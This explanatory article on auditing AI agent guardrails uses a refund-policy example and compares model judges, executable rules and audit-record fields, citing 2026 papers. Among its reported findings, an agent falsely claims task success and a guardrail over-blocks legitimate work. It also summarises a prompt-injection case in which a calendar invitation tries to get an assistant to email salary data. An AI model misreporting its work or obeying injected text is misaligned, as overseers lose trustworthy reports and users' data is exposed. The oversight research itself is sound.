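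The test has no control in which the researchers delete other words of similar length. Deleting the harmful words may also make a prompt harmless, and then any competent guard should change its verdict, whatever reason it gave. The test also covers only correct "unsafe" verdicts, but an auditor is more likely to examine a disputed one. When ARBITER labels a prompt safe, its explanation is always "safe prompt", which gives an auditor nothing to test.

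The written deliberation did less well. Two people read 200 examples and found that it agreed with the final label in about 85% of them. Islam and colleagues call this strong consistency, but for an auditor it means that the deliberation doesn't match the verdict in about one record in seven.

### Safety gains with corrupted explanations

Some guardrails, including LEANGUARD, also send their explanations to the agent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the content of that feedback matters. In its set-up, a language model predicts the consequences of each proposed action. If the predicted consequences are too risky, a gate blocks the action, and the agent receives the feedback and tries again.

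They changed the feedback in five ways. They emptied it, replaced it with unrelated text, damaged its key words, replaced it with filler of similar length, or reversed the whole prediction. They also tried replacing the prediction with the result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. These are some of the results for office-type workflows with Qwen3.5-27B, with both scores out of 100:

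| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text as the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety score was higher with unrelated text than with a real explanation. But the gate still had the original risk judgement in every version except the reversed one, so it could keep blocking the same kinds of action. The experiment shows that the safety gain did not depend on a meaningful explanation, but it does not test whether the explanation was faithful to the guardrail's prediction.

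The explanation seemed to help the agent complete tasks, since task completion fell by 10.5 points without it. The reversed prediction had the highest safety score in the table, probably because an agent that completes almost no tasks has few chances to break a rule.

Fewer policy violations therefore don't show that a shop's guardrail gives accurate explanations. Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee safety either, because agents still committed violations later in the run even when the feedback came from a trial run.

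### Should the shop keep the rationale?

The best argument for rationales is that they give people something specific to dispute. If the judge writes that kettles rarely fail within two days, the customer can send the manufacturer's recall notice. If it writes that the customer used the kettle for two years, the auditor can compare that with the customer's message and find the mistake. With only a "deny", neither would know which claim to check. Both checks work even if the rationale doesn't reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

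Some guards may also be more accurate when they reason, but the evidence is mixed. In one of Islam and colleagues' comparisons, adding two-sided reasoning under ordinary training lowered the F1 score from 83.9 to 77.8. The score rose to 87.1 when they kept the reasoning but used a training method that gives more weight to the label and the evidence phrases. They did not test this method without reasoning, so the gain may come from the training rather than the reasoning. Reasoning slowed ARBITER to 0.66 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a guard that doesn't reason.

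An auditor may stop investigating too early if the rationale is convincing. One who reads "185 words" may not count them. An unfaithful rationale can also lead the shop to fix the wrong thing. If the customer's broken English actually caused the judge's verdict, adding a sentence about early kettle failures to the policy would leave the bias in place, and later rationales might not mention language.

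On balance, the shop should keep the rationale, because its factual claims are easy to check and some of them will expose errors. The record should label it as the judge's output, not as the cause of the verdict. Na suggests saving compute by having a fast classifier decide and a model write a rationale only when someone asks for an audit trail. A rationale written after the verdict can't have caused it, and shows only that someone could make a case for the denial.

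### What each explanation is evidence of

An auditor can recompute a rule engine's verdict from its explanation, so the explanation is evidence of how the verdict came about. Recomputing the verdict does not show whether the recorded facts are true or whether the code matches the written policy.

A model judge's rationale is evidence of what the model wrote when it gave the verdict. To learn whether the remark about two days affected the denial, the auditor has to experiment on the judge, for example by running it several times on the message with and without the phrase "after two days". If the share of denials falls sharply without it, the phrase probably mattered, at least for that message and that version of the model. If the share doesn't fall sharply, the auditor knows that the stated reason was not needed for the denial, but still doesn't know what was.

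## Combining executable rules with a model's judgement

An executable rule always gives the same verdict on the same facts, so an auditor can recompute it. But a rule covers only cases that its author foresaw and that code can test using the facts it has. In LEANGUARD's tests, for example, 34 of the calls that a model judge flagged involved behaviour that no rule covered. A model judge can read a customer's message and decide whether the reported fault sounds plausible, even for a product that nobody considered when writing the policy. Its verdict is harder to check because a rerun may give a different result and the stated reason may not be the real one.

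Better rules can't make up for missing facts. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, prove this for a guardrail that sees only the tool call. Suppose half of all calls for a 90-euro refund come after the customer asked for money back, and the other half after the customer asked for a replacement. The calls look identical, so a guardrail that sees nothing else has to treat them alike and will be wrong about half of them. If it may answer with a probability, its best answer is 50%, which has an average squared error of 0.25. A guardrail that also sees the conversation could get this down to zero. In general, the extra error is

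E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

where A is the call, H is the history before it, and p is the probability that the call complies. The extra error is zero only if the history never changes the answer for a given call.

Executable rules can check more requirements if they are given more facts. Kang and colleagues sorted the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy and found that code can check 14 from the tool call's arguments alone and another 10 by looking up the airline's records. The remaining 19 depend on the conversation, for example on whether the customer confirmed the booking. Code can apply those only if something, usually a language model, first turns the conversation into facts.

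In the refund policy, rules can decide clauses 1 to 3, while clause 4 needs a model judge or a person. The shop can combine rules and a model in three ways. The rules can decide while the model advises, the model can extract facts for the rules to use, or the model can decide only what the rules leave open and refer doubtful cases to a person.

### Rules decide and the model advises

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that deterministic checks should take precedence over a language model's approval: "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse." The paper is about systems that repeatedly rewrite an AI system's prompt to raise its test score, not about runtime guardrails. The deterministic checks examine each proposed edit before a language model reviews it.

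The model in this design can reject an edit that the mechanical checks passed, but it can't approve one that they rejected. A shop would have to choose between giving its judge a similar veto and using it only for advice. If the judge only advises, it writes a note about each refund and the rules alone produce the verdict. An auditor can replay every verdict, but clause 4 has no effect unless someone reads the notes. If the judge has a veto, a refund goes out only if the judge also accepts the story. This enforces clause 4 and never lets through a refund that the rules deny, but the auditor can no longer replay the judge's part of the verdict.

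Wahi has good reasons not to let the model overrule the checks. In one case, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained live passwords and silently discarded its errors, and praised the error handling as defensive. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions did not improve its exact agreement with the reference scores. Making it write its reasons before the score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, but that is only five more code repositories, and a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

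Over about 50 rounds of editing, the system rejected or reversed 13 edits. Six of these passed the mechanical checks and the model's review but lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system detected the drops by running the full test suite, then undid the edits. A refund guardrail can't rely on undoing its mistakes this way, because the money may be gone by the time anyone measures the result.

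### The model extracts facts and rules decide

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that evaluates mental-health chatbots' replies to users. The same design could evaluate tool calls. The researchers drafted four checks from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalized them.

| Check | When it fires | What happens |
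|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | The message signals a crisis or the context is self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 (the US crisis and emergency numbers) | Block the reply and give crisis resources |
| Referral | Severity is at least moderate and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed professional | Keep the reply and add a referral |
| Medication | The reply names a medication and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Block the reply |
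| Non-reinforcement | The context is self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behaviour | Block the reply |

The guardrail records sixteen facts. Seven describe the user's message: four possible crisis signals, the level of distress, the level of impairment in daily life, and the context. The other nine describe the reply, such as whether it names a medication, gives a dose or suggests a professional. Code finds the numbers 988 and 911 by exact text match. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, supplies the other fifteen facts in one call. One of these, whether the reply validates the user's emotion, doesn't affect any check.

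Lyu and colleagues proved seven properties of the rules with a theorem prover, and also ran the rules on all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. One property is an exception, written by a clinician, under which disordered eating alone does not trigger the crisis check. As with LEANGUARD, the proofs cover the rules but not the facts.

### Tracing a disagreement to a fact or a rule

Each verdict comes with the check that decided it, any other checks that fired, and any facts the model could not determine. If someone disputes a blocked reply, a reviewer first compares the extracted facts with the conversation. If a fact is wrong, the problem is in the extraction. If the facts are right but the clinicians would not have wanted the block, the rule needs to change. Otherwise, the guardrail worked as intended.

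The rule on self-injury came from a disagreement of this kind. During a pilot, it was unclear whether self-harm included self-injury without suicidal intent. One clinician decided in writing that it did, and the researchers added a condition to the crisis check. They then applied the new rule to facts they had already extracted, and five of 294 verdicts changed, all from pass to block.

The shop could test version 4 of its refund policy in the same way, by replaying last month's recorded facts to see which verdicts change. With a model judge, it would have to run every case through the model again, and some verdicts would change even if the policy didn't.

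### How the clinicians' rules compare with a judge

Lyu and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge, with the same rule text. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations (35.4%). The judge gave identical answers in three repeated runs, so random variation doesn't explain the difference.

| | Rules on extracted facts | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis number that was already in the reply | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
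| False alarms on the crisis check | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Violations of the crisis check missed | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocks in conversations sampled as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Outcomes that changed at temperature 0.7 | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Time per conversation | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The zero in the first row comes from the exact text match, whose result the judge did not receive. But the same model is also asked whether each reply contains a recognized crisis resource when it extracts the facts, before the exact match replaces its answer. It reported one in 54 of the 55 replies. The model could find the resource but still misapplied the rule as a judge, which is an argument for asking a model narrow factual questions.

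The judge did better on false alarms and harmless conversations, and it might have improved further if it had written out its reasoning. It fired the non-reinforcement check 106 times without reasoning and 35 times with it. In 19 of 20 cases sampled from the 106, the reply contained neither a numeric target nor an affirmation. Reasoning didn't help with the crisis numbers, where the judge still made the same mistake on 54 replies. Llama-3.3-70B is also well behind current models, so a newer model might do better in either role.

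Lyu and colleagues claim that a reviewer can trace a disagreement to a particular rule or fact, not that their verdicts are safer.

### The cost of treating unknown facts as dangerous

The guardrail fails closed. If the model can't tell whether the user is in crisis, the rules assume a crisis, and if the level of distress is unknown, they treat it as high. To check whether this blocks too many replies, the researchers tested the guardrail on 500 borderline health prompts from a benchmark for excessive refusals. The number of blocked replies rose from 30 to 80 after they revised the rules and reworded the extraction questions.

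The recorded facts made it possible to find the cause of the 50 additional blocks. Applying the old rules to the new facts still produced 74 blocks, so the new rules accounted for only 6 of the additional 50. Most of the rest came from a narrower definition of acute distress, which led the model to leave that fact undetermined in 56 conversations. The guardrail blocked all 56 replies.

The guardrail also added a referral to 364 replies, in 359 cases because the model had not determined the level of distress or impairment. Only 56 of the 500 replies went through unchanged. Treating unknown facts as harmless would have reduced the blocks to 24, while sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a person would have produced 431 referrals. The clinicians saw these trade-offs and kept the cautious setting. A shop that plans to refer doubtful refunds to its staff needs to define doubt narrowly,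 or the staff will have to read nearly everything.

Lyu and colleagues say that the guardrail is not ready for users. No clinician labelled the individual facts, so the accuracy of fact extraction is mostly unknown. Both clinicians belonged to the research team, which settled their disagreements on 52 of the 94 reference items by using the more experienced clinician's label. The tests covered single messages and replies, so they can't show how the guardrail handles a risk that emerges over several messages. Nobody has tested whether the recorded facts and rules help an independent auditor find errors, though that is the main reason to use this design.

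### How errors in facts affect the verdict

Suppose a model gets each of sixteen facts right 97% of the time and its errors are independent. The probability that all sixteen are right is

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

About 39% of records would therefore contain at least one wrong fact. This is an upper limit on the share of verdicts that would differ from those the rules would give on the true facts, because a verdict can differ only if at least one fact is wrong, and many wrong facts don't change the verdict.

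The medication check fires if the reply names a medication and also gives a dose or an instruction. Suppose a reply does none of these. If the model wrongly reports a dose, nothing happens as long as it correctly reports that the reply names no medication. The check misfires only if the model gets the medication wrong and also wrongly reports a dose or an instruction:

0.03 × (1 − 0.97²) ≈ 0.0018, or about 0.2%

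At least one of the three facts is wrong 8.7% of the time, but most of these errors have no effect. However, when the reply names a medication without a dose or an instruction, the check misfires 0.97 × (1 − 0.97²) ≈ 5.7% of the time.

The crisis check is more fragile because any one of four signals can trigger it. If the message contains none of them and the reply has no crisis number, errors in those four facts alone cause a false alarm in

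1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.115, or 11.5% of cases

A shop that uses this design should therefore put most effort into the facts that can change a verdict by themselves.

In Lyu and colleagues' test at temperature 0.7, the verdict stayed the same in 71.5% of the conversations in which facts changed between runs. It changed in the other 37, which implies about 130 such conversations in total. The test measures variation, not error, because a model can get the same fact wrong every time.

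Errors are also unlikely to be independent when one model answers all the questions in a single call, because if it misunderstands the message, it may get several facts wrong together. More records would then be entirely correct, up to 97% if all the errors always coincided. But errors that occur together are less likely to be harmless. If the three medication facts were always wrong together, the check would misfire on the first reply 3% of the time instead of 0.2%.

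### Rules with weights

The clinicians' rules are absolute, so one failed check is enough to change the outcome. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) instead gives each rule a weight. GPT-4o extracts the rules from policy documents, makes them more precise and merges duplicates. ShieldAgent groups the rules by action, so it checks only those that concern the current action. Language models and other tools then decide whether each condition is true, and code checks the rules.

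ShieldAgent compares the situation in which the agent acts with the situation in which it doesn't. Each situation gets a probability proportional to e^w, where w is the total weight of the rules it satisfies. The action counts as safe if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where the operator chooses the threshold ε. Suppose a refund violates only clause 3. Not refunding violates nothing, because all the clauses limit refunds. If clause 3 has a weight of 2, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76. If it has a weight of 0.2, they are 0.45 and 0.55, a difference of −0.10. With ε = −0.2, the guardrail would block the refund in the first case and allow it in the second, although it violates clause 3 in both.

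Chen and colleagues learn the weights from examples because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute can cause many false alarms. An auditor can replay the calculation if the record contains the truth values, the weights and the threshold. But the explanation for allowing a refund might be that the rule it violated had a low weight. That makes little sense for clause 2, which says that refunds *never* exceed the amount paid.

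Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of web agents, under two kinds of attack. Each range below covers both kinds.

| Guardrail | Accuracy | False positives | Violated rules identified | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% | 6–7 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 82% | 15–18% | 69–75% | 75–80 |
| GuardAgent | 81–85% | 11–14% | 56–70% | 59–62 |
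| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% | 31–34 |

For an auditor, the share of violated rules identified matters most. When given the whole policy, GPT-4o judged three-quarters of the runs correctly but identified less than a third of the violated rules. Checking one rule at a time identified many more but produced more false positives, because a single mistaken violation was enough to flag a run.

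Chen and colleagues designed the attacks to violate policies they had already extracted, so the results don't show what happens if the extraction misses a clause. On each of the six websites in a separate live test, ShieldAgent raised the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy. Compliance was still only 50.7% on GitLab, up from 22.8%, and 80.5% on the best site.

### The model decides what the rules leave open

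In PolicyGuard, a guardrail by Kang and colleagues, a language model reads the policy, a checklist for the tool and the full conversation before each call that would change data. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

The comparison system, ToolGuard, uses code that has no access to the conversation. The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent solved in all four attempts.

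| Agent | No guardrail | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard did badly with Sonnet because it blocked legitimate changes. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, Sonnet solved 13 without a guardrail, 5 with ToolGuard and 15 with PolicyGuard. The model's performance depended on the conversation. With GPT 5.4, 26% of runs on these tasks succeeded when PolicyGuard had no checklist. Without the conversation as well, none of 104 runs succeeded. PolicyGuard's benefit was much smaller outside the airline tasks, at one additional task solved out of 114 in each of retail and telecom.

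PolicyGuard was less reliable when users lied about approvals. GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard was right in all four attempts on all 24 tasks where the agent should refuse, but on only 21 when the user falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request. A rule that looks up the approval in a database doesn't rely on the user's claim, so the shop should keep clause 3 in code even though a model can read it.

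*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes an agent that turns a goal into a plan with an executable test for each step. Before the agent starts, a short script takes about a millisecond to check that the plan mentions the files, tests and error handling that the goal asks for. If the script finds no problem, a language model spends about three seconds looking for missing requirements. The model can't overrule the script, and an answer that software can't parse counts as a failure.

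In Deng's tests, the model judge was stricter than the script, even though it can recognise different wording. With plans from a weak model, the script blocked six of seven tasks and the model judge blocked all seven. For example, it blocked a plan that named the right file because the plan had no test for thread safety (whether code works when several processes use it at once). The planner wrote new plans for each run, so this was not a direct comparison, and there were only seven tasks.

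Without either check, the agent completed two of the seven tasks and falsely claimed success on three. With either one, it made no false claims but completed nothing. In a larger test on real software problems, Goal-Autopilot used both checks and made false claims in only 5 of 750 runs, compared with 253 for a similar system without enforced tests, but it still solved none of the problems. Adding a second check can only increase the number of blocks, so a shop that does this has to count the legitimate refunds it blocks as well as the bad ones.

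### Choosing a design for the refund shop

The numbers in this table come from different tasks and models, so they show where each design has costs but can't rank the designs.

| Design | Coverage | False blocks | Cost | What an auditor can replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | Clauses 1 to 3 | Unforeseen cases and failed lookups | Very low | The whole verdict |
| Rules decide, model advises | Clauses 1 to 3, with a note on clause 4 | Same as rules alone | One model call, which need not delay the refund | The verdict, but not the note |
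| Model extracts facts, rules decide | Anything the listed facts can express | 22 of 50 harmless conversations in the clinicians' test | 14 seconds, against 4 for a judge | The verdict from the facts, but not the extraction |
| Weighted rules | The same, but minor violations may pass | 4–6% in ShieldAgent's tests | 31–34 seconds | The verdict from the facts, weights and threshold |
| Rules first, model decides the rest | All four clauses | Those of the rules plus those of the model | A model call only if the rules pass | The rules' part of the verdict |
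| Model judge for everything | All four clauses | 4 of 50 harmless conversations in the clinicians' test | 4 seconds | Only the handling of the prompt and output |

Running the rules first suits the refund policy best. Code checks clauses 1 to 3 and denies the refund if any of them fails. If they all pass, the judge assesses whether the customer's story is plausible. The guardrail allows the refund if the judge rates the story plausible. If it doesn't, or if its answer is unreadable, the guardrail refers the request to a person.

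With this arrangement, the judge can't approve a refund larger than what the customer paid, bypass the supervisor, or deny a refund by itself. An auditor can replay every automatic denial. For an allowed refund, the auditor can replay the three rules but has to read the message to assess clause 4.

The rules will still deny some refunds that a sensible person would allow, such as 110 euros when the supervisor approved 120. If the model could make an exception, a persuasive customer might talk it into others. The model can instead add a note to the denial saying that the approval covers a larger amount, and a supervisor can approve the 110 euros or change the rule.

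The shop could also use a rule to check part of clause 4. A model could extract the product, the fault and the date the fault appeared, and the rule could refer any message that lacks one of these to a person. An auditor could compare the three details with the message in seconds. But a customer can give all three in a story that makes no sense, so a person or a model still has to judge whether the story is plausible.

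## What a verdict record must contain

An auditor who reviews the denied refund months later wants to know whether version 3 of the policy required the denial. By then the order's balance may have changed, a supervisor may have approved a larger amount, and the shop may be using version 5. The record must therefore preserve the policy version, order balance, and approved amount that the guardrail used at the time.

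### From the auditor's questions to the fields

| The auditor's question | Fields | What can go wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent propose? | Agent, customer, tool and every argument | "Refund requested" fits 14 euros as well as 140 |
| What were the facts? | Each value, its source and the time of the lookup | The auditor uses today's balance |
| Which policy applied? | Version, text and code | The auditor applies version 5 to a version 3 case |
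| Why this verdict? | The verdict, each clause's result and any errors | A failed lookup looks like a missing approval |
| Had anyone approved it? | Approver, order, amount, time, and whether the approval was still unused | An approval for 120 euros passes for one for 140 |
| Did the action run? | Not sent, succeeded, failed or unknown | A refund that timed out looks paid |

The record must contain times so that an auditor can tell whether an approval came before or after the verdict. Suppose the supervisor approves the full 140 euros five minutes after the denial. Without times in the record, an auditor who finds that approval in the database would conclude that the guardrail had made a mistake.

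The shop should archive both the text and the code that ran, since the two may not match. A version number alone is not enough, because someone could edit version 3 without changing the number.

### The record of the denied refund

With invented identifiers, the record could look like this:

```
record      V-20417, 5 October 2026, 14:02:11
action      issue_refund: order A-1093, 140.00 EUR, to original card
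agent       refund-agent 2.3, for customer C-512
facts       signed-in customer  C-512        session service  14:02:10
            order owner         C-512        order database   14:02:10
            amount paid         200.00 EUR   order database   14:02:10
            already refunded     50.00 EUR   payment database 14:02:10
            approval            P-77         approval table   14:02:10
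approval    P-77: order A-1093, 120.00 EUR, supervisor S-09, 13:51:40, unused
policy      refunds, version 3, with digests of its text and code
clauses     1 holds; 2 holds (140 <= 150); 3 fails (approved 120, not 140);
            4 not evaluated
errors      none
verdict     deny, because of clause 3
execution   not sent
```

The auditor can re-evaluate each clause from the facts and compare the result with the recorded one. Clause 4 has no result because the rules had already denied the refund, so the shop never called the model judge. The auditor can also use the order number to find other verdicts on the same order, including those on later refunds of 90 and 50 euros that avoid the approval threshold.

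The record needs to distinguish "no approval found" from "lookup failed", as LEANGUARD's does. An empty approval field could mean either, or that the software wasn't designed to save approvals.

### Extra fields for a model judge

If the rules pass and a model judge decides clause 4, the record also needs:

- the provider and the dated model version
- the full prompt, including the policy text and the customer's message as the model received them
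- the settings, such as temperature and the required output format
- the raw output, before any code extracts a verdict from it
- the version of the extraction code

If a guardrail takes the majority verdict of five runs, the record should include all five outputs. A record that contains only "plausible, by majority" doesn't show whether the vote was five to zero or three to two. The record should also include failed attempts, because a guardrail that retries until it gets a readable answer may discard an unfavourable answer it couldn't read.

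When a model only extracts facts for the rules, the source column should name the model and the message it read. "Fault appeared after two days" is much weaker evidence if a model inferred it than if the customer entered it in a form.

### One missing field, any number of events

Nian and colleagues prove a simple result about missing fields. Let π be a policy that a machine can check, F_π the fields needed to decide it, and S_π the steps in the run that could supply them. The record is L, and ⊥ means undecidable. The result applies when S_π contains at least one step:

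if a field in F_π is missing from the record of every step in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥

An auditor can decide whether the policy was followed only if the records of the relevant steps together contain every required field. If no entry contains the approved amount, for example, the auditor can't recover it by combining entries.

Suppose the shop's software saves each approval as "approved: yes", with the supervisor and the order but no amount. No number of these records would show that a supervisor approved the right amount. An auditor reviewing the denied refund would see a request for 140 euros and an approval, but could not tell whether the guardrail was right to deny it.

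Nian and colleagues measure the damage with the structural policy decidability rate (SPDR), the share of policies that an auditor can decide from the record:

SPDR = policies with a result of "comply" or "violate" / all policies

Treating clauses 1 to 3 as separate policies, the missing amount leaves clauses 1 and 2 decidable:

SPDR = 2/3 ≈ 67%

Clause 4 does not count, because the measure covers only machine-checkable policies. Including it would give 2/4, or 50%. If the shop treated clauses 1 to 3 as one policy, the rate would be zero. Two companies can therefore compare their rates only if they divide their policies the same way. A company with no written rules scores 100% by definition, since it has no undecidable policy.

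The result also treats the required fields as fixed, although they can depend on the case. A refund of 90 euros needs no approval, so an auditor can decide clause 3 without the approved amount. If 950 of 1,000 refunds were for 100 euros or less, the auditor could still check all three clauses for those 950. The shop should report the share of decidable verdicts alongside the SPDR, and give it separately for refunds above 100 euros, which need approval.

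Other evidence, such as the supervisor's email approving 120 euros, can sometimes make up for a missing field. But Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that was never recorded and left no other trace.

When evidence is missing, a fail-closed guardrail denies a refund because it has to act before anyone can find the evidence. An auditor has to report that the question is undecidable. Zhao constructs an example in which an email has no recorded approval and was sent during an hour for which the authorization server's log was lost in a storage migration. Calling the email a violation would be a mistake, because someone may have approved it. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

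### A certificate issued with the decision

Because nobody can add a missing field afterwards, the guardrail should start the record when it makes the decision. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes an "action certificate" that the system builds in five steps:

1. Before the action, it decides whether to allow it, block it, simulate it first or ask for approval.
2. It opens a record for the action.
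3. It saves the assumptions behind the action, such as "the customer has returned the product".
4. It waits for a person if the policy requires approval.
5. It adds the outcome and closes the record.

The finished certificate is

C(a) = (E(a), Q_r(a), Q_h(a), P(a), I(a))

Here a is the action, and E is an "envelope" describing the action and its context. Q_r holds receipts from the software that ran the agent, and Q_h holds the human approvals. P is the material for replay, and I contains references for checking integrity. The "proof" in the title is a bundle of evidence, unlike LEANGUARD's mathematical proofs.

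Some of the certificate's fields would improve the refund record. The envelope lists who requested the action, who owns the policy and who has final authority. It also describes the action's effects outside the company, including the destination, whose account the agent used and whether anyone can reverse the action. A refund to a new bank account deserves more attention than one of the same amount to the original card.

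The certificate also classifies how far an approval could have stopped the action:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pre-execution gate | The system could hold the action until someone approved it |
| Delegated runtime control | Another guardrail enforced the decision |
| Runtime controlled | The action ran without a hard approval gate |
| Observe only | The evidence arrived after the action had run or the agent had stopped |

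Without this field, a supervisor's click might look like authorization even if the money had already gone. Blocked actions also get a certificate, which Wang calls a non-execution proof. Many logs record only what tools did, so a customer who disputes a denial may find no record of it.

During replay, the system recomputes the envelope, risk assessment, policy snapshot and evidence digest, then reports missing evidence and any differences. A difference doesn't necessarily mean the original verdict was wrong. Once the shop adopts version 4, a comparison with the current policy will show a difference for every old verdict, and the auditor will still need version 3 to check them.

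Wang tested the design on 24 scenarios, each run in four types of agent software, which produced 96 traces. The system chose the expected response every time, while static rules chose it 58.3% of the time. The system's accuracy fell to 87.5% without the information on external effects and to 91.7% without the approval classes. These results are weak evidence because Wang, who is affiliated with a company, withheld the scenarios and decision thresholds. Outsiders can't rerun the test or tell how closely the scenarios match the system's own categories.

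A well-designed record format can't supply information that the agent software never sends. On average, the certificates contained only 51.6% of the expected receipts from the agent software. Wang attributes this to including software that reports events only after they happen.

### Fields for an authorization log

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and recommend seven groups of fields. For the denied refund they would contain roughly this:

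| Group | For the denied refund |
|---|---|
| Intent | The customer's complaint and the agent's task |
| Authorization context | Who gave the agent its authority, for what and until when |
| Tool inputs | The order and 140 euros, with sensitive fields redacted |
| Tool outputs | Earlier lookups, such as 200 euros paid |
| Delegation at the time of the call | Customer, shop, agent and any sub-agents |
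| Policy decision | Deny, the matching rule, a risk score and the approval status |
| Provenance links | The messages and tool outputs that led to the request |

This list covers the agent's authority and the origin of its request better than the refund record does. But "approval status" is not enough for clause 3, so the shop would have to put the approved amount in the authorization context. The list also omits the policy version and the time of each lookup.

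Provenance links matter most when outside text has influenced the agent. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The guardrail denies both the salary lookup and the email, because the user authorized only calendar reading and untrusted text prompted both actions. Its record includes the matching rule and the untrusted source. The user can then confirm the denial, approve the action once or narrow what the agent may do. Without the link to the invitation, the record would show only that the assistant tried to send out the user's salary details.

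Many companies lack even the basic chain of authority. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all environments.

### Complete records and personal data

A complete log can contain the whole task, the model's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. It can also conflict with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, under which organizations should collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

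The conflict is manageable for clauses 1 to 3, because the auditor needs amounts, times and identifiers, but not the customer's name or address. The shop can replace the customer number with a pseudonym, as long as the signed-in customer and the order's owner get the same pseudonym when they are the same person. Recording only "owner matches: yes" would reveal less, but the auditor would have to trust the guardrail's comparison.

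Clause 4 is harder because the auditor can't judge whether the customer's story is plausible without reading the message, which may mention an illness or a family dispute. If the shop redacts the stored prompt, the auditor no longer has what the model received. A better arrangement is to encrypt the message, store it separately with tighter access and an earlier deletion date, and keep a digest of it in the verdict record. After the shop deletes the message, nobody can reassess clause 4, but the evidence for the other three clauses remains.

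A digest does not automatically hide the value it was computed from. There are only 20,000 possible amounts from one cent to 200 euros, so anyone could compute the digest of each and find the match. To prevent this, the shop would have to add a secret random value to the amount before computing the digest.

Surapani and colleagues also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individuals. This can work for statistics on thousands of refunds but not for checking a single verdict, because the noise could turn the approved 120 euros into 140. It is more useful here to follow Zhao's advice for independent logs, which is to keep only the fields that the decision rule needs and to limit access and retention.

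### What the EU AI Act asks for

High-risk AI systems must technically allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The article's second paragraph, reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 12*, requires the logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation.

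Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not list the fields of a verdict record, and aai-institute's *Record keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The article's third paragraph does list periods of use, reference databases and matched input data, but it covers only the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. Some summaries mistakenly present these items as a general minimum.

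Keeping the logs is a separate duty. Article 19 requires providers to retain the logs they control. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep theirs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide. A deployer that deletes all its logs after six months may be unable to answer a later complaint.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, leaves the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged but postpones the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products regulated under Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amendment cites delayed technical standards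 as one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

These duties probably don't apply to the refund shop. Surapani and colleagues explain that a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, and that some systems in an Annex III field are exempt if they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. An agent that handles ordinary refunds doesn't obviously belong to any of those fields. The duties could apply to a similar agent that decided who receives a public benefit.

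Ordinary event logs may still not record enough for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI work together, because failures often come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. In the refund case, a log could record that the supervisor clicked "approve" but not what was on the screen. If the screen displayed the order but not the amount, the supervisor may have approved the 120-euro refund without knowing how much it was for.

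### Standards and drafts as of late 2026

More detailed guidance is on the way. Zhao gives the status of these documents in September 2026:

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, stage 50.20 since 28 August | Logging by AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | European draft, "Under Approval" | Logging, as part of a framework for trustworthy AI |
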